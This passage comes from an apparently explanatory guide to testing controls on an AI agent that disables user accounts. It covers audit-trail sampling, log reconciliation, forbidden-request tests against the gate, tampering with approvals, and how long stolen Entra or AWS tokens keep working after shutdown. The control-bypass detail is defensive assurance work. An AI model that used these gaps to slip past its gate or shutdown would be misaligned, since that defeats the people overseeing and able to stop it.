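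| Completeness | Match the target system's records against the pipeline's | No unexplained differences | Lost records, or somebody using the credential outside the pipeline |
| Permission | Send forbidden requests straight to the gate and the target system | No forbidden request succeeds | Limits that exist only in the prompt |
| Approval | Change a request after a person has approved it | The gate refuses it | Approvals that don't cover the exact action |
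| Shutdown | Disable the agent identity and time the last accepted call | One minute at the gate, 15 at the directory | Tokens that outlive the account |
| Ownership | Ask each named owner to stop the pipeline | Each stops it within 20 minutes | An owner who has left, or who lacks the access |

The time limits are arbitrary, and a company should set its own before it runs the tests.

### Published criteria

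NIST plans to publish control overlays for AI agents. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of security controls tailored from a standard baseline. These controls come from SP 800-53, the catalogue that contains AU-3 and AU-10. The project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, last updated on 20 October 2026, proposes one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. The only overlay text on the page so far is an annotated outline for predictive AI, so no supplier can yet claim to meet either agent overlay. Assessors can still use the existing SP 800-53 controls.

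OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of web security risks, has released a stable version 1.0 of its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, with 191 testable requirements in 12 chapters. Each requirement has a level from 1 to 3. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most production systems, and level 3 for uses such as critical infrastructure. Requirement numbers may change between versions, so an assessor should include the version when citing one, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, which requires agents' credentials to rotate on a defined schedule.

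The ninth chapter, OWASP's *Orchestration and Agentic Action*, requires limits on an agent's running time, spending and number of parallel tasks, though the final chapter's wording may differ. At level 2, software must stop a chain of requests that exceeds its limits. The invented company's cap on disabled accounts applies the same idea to harm instead of resource use. OWASP leaves governance to other frameworks, so the company will have to write its own criteria for the ownership test.

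### Tracing 60 past changes

The assessor should draw the sample from the target systems' logs, because a sample from the pipeline's own log can't include changes that the pipeline failed to record.

For each change, someone starts with the target system's entry and looks for the other four linked records. The trace succeeds only if the fingerprints match and the approval or standing authorisation was in force at the time. It fails if the approver is listed as "system", even if the rest of the ticket is complete.

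If a share *p* of all changes is untraceable, the chance that 60 random changes all trace successfully is:

(1 − *p*)^60

If one change in twenty were untraceable (*p* = 5%), the chance of a perfect result would be about 4.6%. That chance is 5% when *p* is 4.9%, which is the upper limit for the untraceable share. A perfect result therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the untraceable share is below about 5%. If one of the 60 fails, the limit rises to about 7.7%.

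In a quarter with 1,500 changes, a 4.9% failure rate would still mean about 73 untraceable changes. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 successful traces, which may be worth the effort if software can do most of the matching.

A random sample can also miss a rare kind of change. If 20 of the 1,500 changes were night-time disablements, the sample would have a 44% chance of including none of them. The assessor should trace all 20 separately.

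A change can be traced successfully and still be wrong. Tomas's approval of the request to disable Priya's account would pass this test, even though she was at her desk. The sample also leaves out alerts that the model closed, because closing an alert changes nothing in the directory. To check those, the company can have an analyst reread a second sample, drawn from the closed alerts in the alert store.

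### Matching the two sets of records

Suppose the directory shows that the agent identity disabled accounts 84 times over seven weeks, while the pipeline logged 81. If all 81 match directory records, three (3.6%) of the 84 are unexplained. This figure needs no confidence level because the assessor compared every record from those weeks.

The assessor should match individual entries by case number rather than just subtract the totals. If two of the pipeline's 81 entries describe disablements that never happened, only 79 match real changes, and five real changes are unexplained.

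The pipeline may have lost records while several programs were writing at once, or the two logs may start their day at different hours. A thief who used the credential to call the directory directly would also leave this gap. If the pipeline lost a record, there are usually other traces of the action, such as an approval or a ticket. A call from an unfamiliar network address suggests theft. Until somebody explains the three disablements, the company should treat them as a possible break-in.

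The trace test could miss this problem. If 3.6% of a large number of changes were untraceable, a random sample of 60 would include no untraceable ones about 11% of the time.

Comparing the two logs can't reveal changes that neither recorded. To look for such changes, the assessor can list every currently disabled account and ask for the record that explains why it was disabled. This won't find an account that somebody has since re-enabled, but it doesn't depend on the directory having logged every change.

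### Sending forbidden requests

The permission test leaves out the model, because the model may decline to disable an administrator's account even when the permissions would allow it. In a test environment, the tester writes each request by hand in the format the model would use and submits it to the gate. The tester then sends the same request directly to the directory with the pipeline's credential, as someone who had stolen the credential would.

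The company's permission table supplies the cases.

| Request | Gate | Directory | Likely fault if a request that should fail succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable an administrator's account | Refuses | Refuses | The pipeline's role covers too many accounts |
| Disable the same account under an old identifier | Refuses | Refuses | The rule compares names, not accounts |
| Change the sign-in policy | Refuses | Refuses | Another program's permission is still there |
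| Remove someone from the administrators' group | Refuses | Refuses | The pipeline can change its own limits |
| Disable an ordinary account that has no suspicious sign-in | Refuses | May accept | The gate doesn't check the evidence |
| Disable a sixth account within an hour | Refuses | May accept | The counter is missing or resets too early |

The directory can't read alerts or count actions per hour, so it may accept the last two requests. That is tolerable only if the credential stays in the small separate service that does the counting. The tester should therefore search the pipeline's computer for a copy of the credential and try to call the directory from there.

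The tester should also disconnect the alert store and send a normal request. The gate can't check the evidence, so it should refuse. The test should include some permitted requests too, because otherwise a gate that refused everything would get a perfect score.

The controls pass if no forbidden request is accepted and every refusal is logged, much as Fatouros and colleagues propose in an evaluation plan they haven't yet carried out. One refusal is good evidence because the gate, unlike a model, is consistent. But that evidence applies only to the test environment, so the tester should compare fingerprints of the gate's rules, and the permissions on the agent's account, with those in production.

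### Changing a request after approval

For the approval test, Tomas approves disabling one test account. Before the playbook runs, the tester holds the request, replaces the target with another test account and then releases the request. The gate should refuse it. If it doesn't, the approval is probably linked only to the case number, and any action in that case could run under the same approval.

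The tester can then try some less obvious changes:

- Send the original request after the approval has expired.
- Close the alert as a false alarm between the approval and the action.
- Send two identical copies at the same moment. A gate that checks both before marking the approval as used will run both.
- Give two test accounts the same displayed name and swap their staff numbers. If the gate accepts the swap, the fingerprint covers the words on Tomas's screen but not the account behind them.

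An unchanged request should still go through once. A draft of OWASP's agent chapter includes this kind of control at level 2, where an approval must apply only to the exact values the approver saw.

At level 1, the same draft requires explicit human approval for privileged actions, such as changes to users' access. A strict assessor could therefore fail the night-time authorisation Mei Tan proposed for the invented company, because nobody approves each disablement. The company should check the wording in version 1.0 and, if the requirement remains, either record an exception or pay for night cover.

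### Timing the shutdown

Leila can stop the pipeline by setting the gate to refuse every request. That doesn't help if a thief has copied the pipeline's token and calls the directory without going through the gate. In that case, Omar has to disable the agent identity. The company should measure how long each method takes.

To test the second, the tester gets a fresh token, copies it to another computer and makes one harmless change to a test account every second. Omar disables the identity, and the tester notes the time of the last accepted call. The tester should keep making calls until the token's expiry time has passed, because one refusal doesn't prove that the shutdown has reached every server. The tester should also try to get a new token.

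#### Why an issued token keeps working

A disabled agent identity can't get new tokens, according to Microsoft, but a token it already has may remain usable. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), from the security company ERNW's blog Insinuator, explains why. Entra's tokens are normally self-contained, so the target system checks the signature, expiry time and permissions in the token without querying Entra to see whether the account still exists. Microsoft gives access tokens a random default lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes.

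Microsoft's remedy is continuous access evaluation, in which Entra notifies target systems of certain events so that they can refuse a token before it expires. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* describes the version for software accounts, which covers disabling or deleting a service principal, but only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read and change Entra accounts. A program has to opt in, and managed identities, whose credentials Azure handles, can't use it. Microsoft doesn't say there whether it covers agent identities, which build on service principals, so the company has to test this.

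The tester can check whether a token supports early refusal by decoding it and looking for `xms_cc` with the value `cp1`. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that an administrator can also trigger the refusal by marking a service principal as compromised, and can use a sign-in policy to block that principal from then on.

Microsoft warns that early refusal can take up to 15 minutes. When ERNW timed it for user accounts, Graph took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. ERNW ran each combination only three times, so these figures are rough, but they are a good reason to repeat the shutdown test several times and keep the slowest result.

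Only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could inspect also supported early refusal. Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys, did not, and neither did Intune, which manages devices. A pipeline that acts on several systems therefore needs a separate shutdown test for each. The tests should also cover anything the pipeline reaches with an API key, a fixed password for software, because according to Microsoft such access bypasses Entra.

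Opting in can make matters worse, because Microsoft relies on early refusal and lets some of these tokens last up to 28 hours. ERNW found the longer lifetime at only seven of the 33 services. But if Omar removed the agent's role instead of disabling its identity, one of these longer-lived tokens might keep working into the next day, because Microsoft doesn't list role removal among the events that trigger early refusal. ERNW didn't test role removal.

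A location rule may be a better defence against a stolen token. In ERNW's tests with user accounts, the target always refused a token sent from a forbidden network address immediately. Microsoft supports location rules for service principals that call Graph, so the company could try a rule that accepts the agent's token only from the pipeline's address.

#### How AWS differs

AWS says the temporary credentials for a role last one hour by default and up to 12 hours if an administrator allows it. But AWS checks the role's permissions on every request, so removing them also affects credentials already issued, although the change may take a few minutes, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*.

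AWS also has a "Revoke active sessions" button, whose name could mislead someone in a hurry. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* says it blocks sessions that began before the click or within about 30 seconds after it. Anyone who can still take on the role can start a new session after that. To stop the pipeline completely, Omar should attach a deny-all rule to the role. The test should include another attempt a minute after he clicks the button.

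#### What the delay could cost

Suppose the stolen token has 60 minutes left when Omar disables the identity, and the directory can't refuse a token before it expires. At one call a second, the thief can disable another 3,600 accounts, or five if every request has to pass the cap.

| How long the token keeps working | Further disablements without a cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 5 |
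| 15 minutes | 900 | 5 |
| 60 minutes | 3,600 | 5 |
| 90 minutes | 3,960, which is every ordinary account | 10 |
| 28 hours | 3,960 | 20 |

The right-hand column applies both of the company's limits, five disablements in any hour and ten in any 24 hours. A 28-hour token therefore allows ten in the first 24 hours and ten more in the last four. These figures hold only if the thief can't bypass the service that counts disablements. If the permission test found a copy of the credential elsewhere, the middle column applies.

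After the test, Omar has to re-enable the identity, which restores all its old permissions without anyone approving them again. This is convenient after a drill, but after a real theft he should remove the permissions before re-enabling the identity and have each permission's owner approve it again.

### Asking the owners to stop it

The assessor phones Leila, Omar, Mei Tan and Ruth, and then their deputies, using only the contact details in the company's registry of agents. Each of them has to stop the pipeline with their own access while analysts stand by to take over its work. At least one call should be at night.

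Someone may answer within a minute and still fail the test because they never accepted the role of owner or know only which colleague to ask. The owner may also lack the `PutRolePolicy` permission, which AWS requires to revoke a role's sessions. An administrator role that needs someone else's approval to activate could also be useless at 3 a.m. if no approver is available.

Only Leila is allowed to restart the pipeline, so the assessor should ask someone else, such as Omar, to try. If Omar succeeds, he could restart it before Ruth has dealt with the reason she stopped it.

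The company should add these delays to the result of the shutdown test. If Omar takes 12 minutes to answer and three to sign in, and the token works for another hour, a thief has 75 minutes from the first phone call. Without a cap, that is enough time to disable every ordinary account.

### When to repeat the tests

| Test | Regular schedule | Changes that should trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Every three months | A new model, playbook, target system or log format |
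| Completeness | Every day, by software | An update to any product that writes the logs |
| Permission | Every month | A change to the gate's rules, the tools, the account lists or the agent's role |
| Approval | Every three months | A change to the approval service, the gate or the ticketing system |
| Shutdown | Every three months | A new target system, credential type or token setting |
| Ownership | Twice a year | A new owner or deputy, or a change to who can stop the pipeline |

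Software can run the permission test automatically before any rule change goes live. The OWASP chapter recommends something similar at level 3 for the rules that limit an agent's spending and running time. The shutdown and ownership tests take people's time and interrupt the pipeline, so they are the most likely to be postponed. When Mei Tan signs a standing authorisation, Leila should schedule these tests for a date before the authorisation ends.

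A new model requires another trace test, because the records have to show the new version and an authorisation that covers it. The assessor should draw the 60 changes for that test only from after the switch, since changes made by the old model can't show whether the new model's records connect to each other. The permission test doesn't need repeating because it never uses the model.
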